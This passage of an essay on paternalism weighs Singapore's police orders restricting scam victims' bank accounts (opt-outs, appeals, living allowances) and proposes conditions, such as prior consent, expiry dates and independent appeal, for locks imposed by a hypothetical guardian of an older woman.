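Sun replied that the time limit already protected autonomy. If someone still wants to pay the scammer after the maximum period, she said, "the responsibility must lie with the individual". She didn't accept an opt-out. She said police might not issue an order if a sibling agreed to monitor the victim's transactions through a joint account, but the police would make the final decision.

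A patient scammer could talk a victim through Poa's opt-out. One solution would be to honour an opt-out only if the person made it before she met the suspected scammer. The police won't always know when they met, but this would at least let a person who objects on principle opt out while nobody is deceiving her.

Around 90% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the proposals. This is weaker evidence of consent than it sounds, because some respondents described relatives or friends who had fallen for scams, and supporting a lock on someone else is different from accepting one on oneself. Elster warned in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that rules which look like a society binding itself often let some people bind others.

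The orders also restrict more than they need to. The government wanted to exempt joint accounts on which every holder must approve each payment, and to let regular bill payments continue. Banks said they couldn't do this without major changes to their systems, and in March 2026 the government said it had decided not to prioritise the work on more limited restrictions. Dworkin argued in 1972 that society should use a less restrictive way to achieve the same protection if one exists, even at considerable expense. By that standard, the need to change the banks' systems is a weak reason for keeping the broader restrictions.

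Appeals are another weak point, because the police both issue the orders and hear the appeals. Sun answered that a senior officer in the Commercial Affairs Department approves each order, while the Commissioner decides appeals. In September 2026, Parliament debated a bill that would let the police disable accounts they suspect are involved in scams. One member asked for someone outside the police to hear appeals. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, replied for the government that the appeal process needed careful thought because scammers would coach people on what to say.

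Coaching is a reason to check an appellant's claims, but a judge can do that as well as a police officer. Singapore already has such a system for online content. The same bill would let a computer program issue orders against scam content, and Goh said anyone affected could eventually appeal to a tribunal with a district judge or magistrate. The owner of a blocked website would therefore have a more independent appeal than a pensioner who can't use her savings.

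### Conditions that different views could accept

People who disagree about paternalism could still agree on some conditions for a hard-to-remove protection.

Prior consent should be the normal basis for a guardian's locks. It is easy to ask Maureen for it when she sets up the guardian and nobody is pressing her for money. If there is no prior consent, as with Singapore's orders, the authority should have evidence of a particular fraud and should first try to persuade the person.

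An expiry date on a restriction should appeal to several sides of the debate. It respects the person's later self by eventually letting them decide, and it fits Feinberg's view that an intervention can last while others find out whether a choice is voluntary. It also limits the harm if the judgement behind the restriction was wrong. Whoever extends a restriction should have to give new reasons, since otherwise a 30-day order extended five times is hardly different from a single 180-day order.

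The person should be able to appeal to a human who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work for the organisation that did. For Maureen's guardian, this could be an ombudsman or an outside adviser she accepts in advance. She should receive the main evidence against her friend so that she can respond to it.

She also needs money to live on while she waits. Fadli Fawzi (2026), in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, suggested automatically releasing modest sums from frozen accounts so that people don't need permission to buy groceries. Sun had worried that scammers would exploit any access to money, but a small weekly allowance would limit that risk. Ten of the first 12 people under an order asked for living expenses, so making everyone apply seems unnecessary.

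Restrictions should also interfere with money before they interfere with relationships. The woman in Singapore could still talk to the man she believed was Musk, even though she couldn't pay him. If Maureen's guardian mistakenly stopped her from contacting a friend, she could lose the friendship as well as some time. Blocking contact therefore needs stronger consent or better evidence than holding a payment.

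These conditions wouldn't satisfy a strict follower of Mill, who would say the choice is Maureen's once she has calmly heard the evidence, and would object to any order that continues after that. He could accept a lock she had chosen herself, as long as she could eventually get out of it.

Some families would object that the conditions are too weak. If the woman in Singapore hadn't already signed a power of attorney, she would have regained control of the couple's remaining savings in January, while still talking to the scammers. Her daughters might reasonably ask why the law should protect her for 180 days and then stop. The best reply is that a longer restriction needs a different justification, such as a finding by doctors or a court that she can no longer manage her money. Some victims are mentally well but believe a lie, and the law would eventually let them lose everything.
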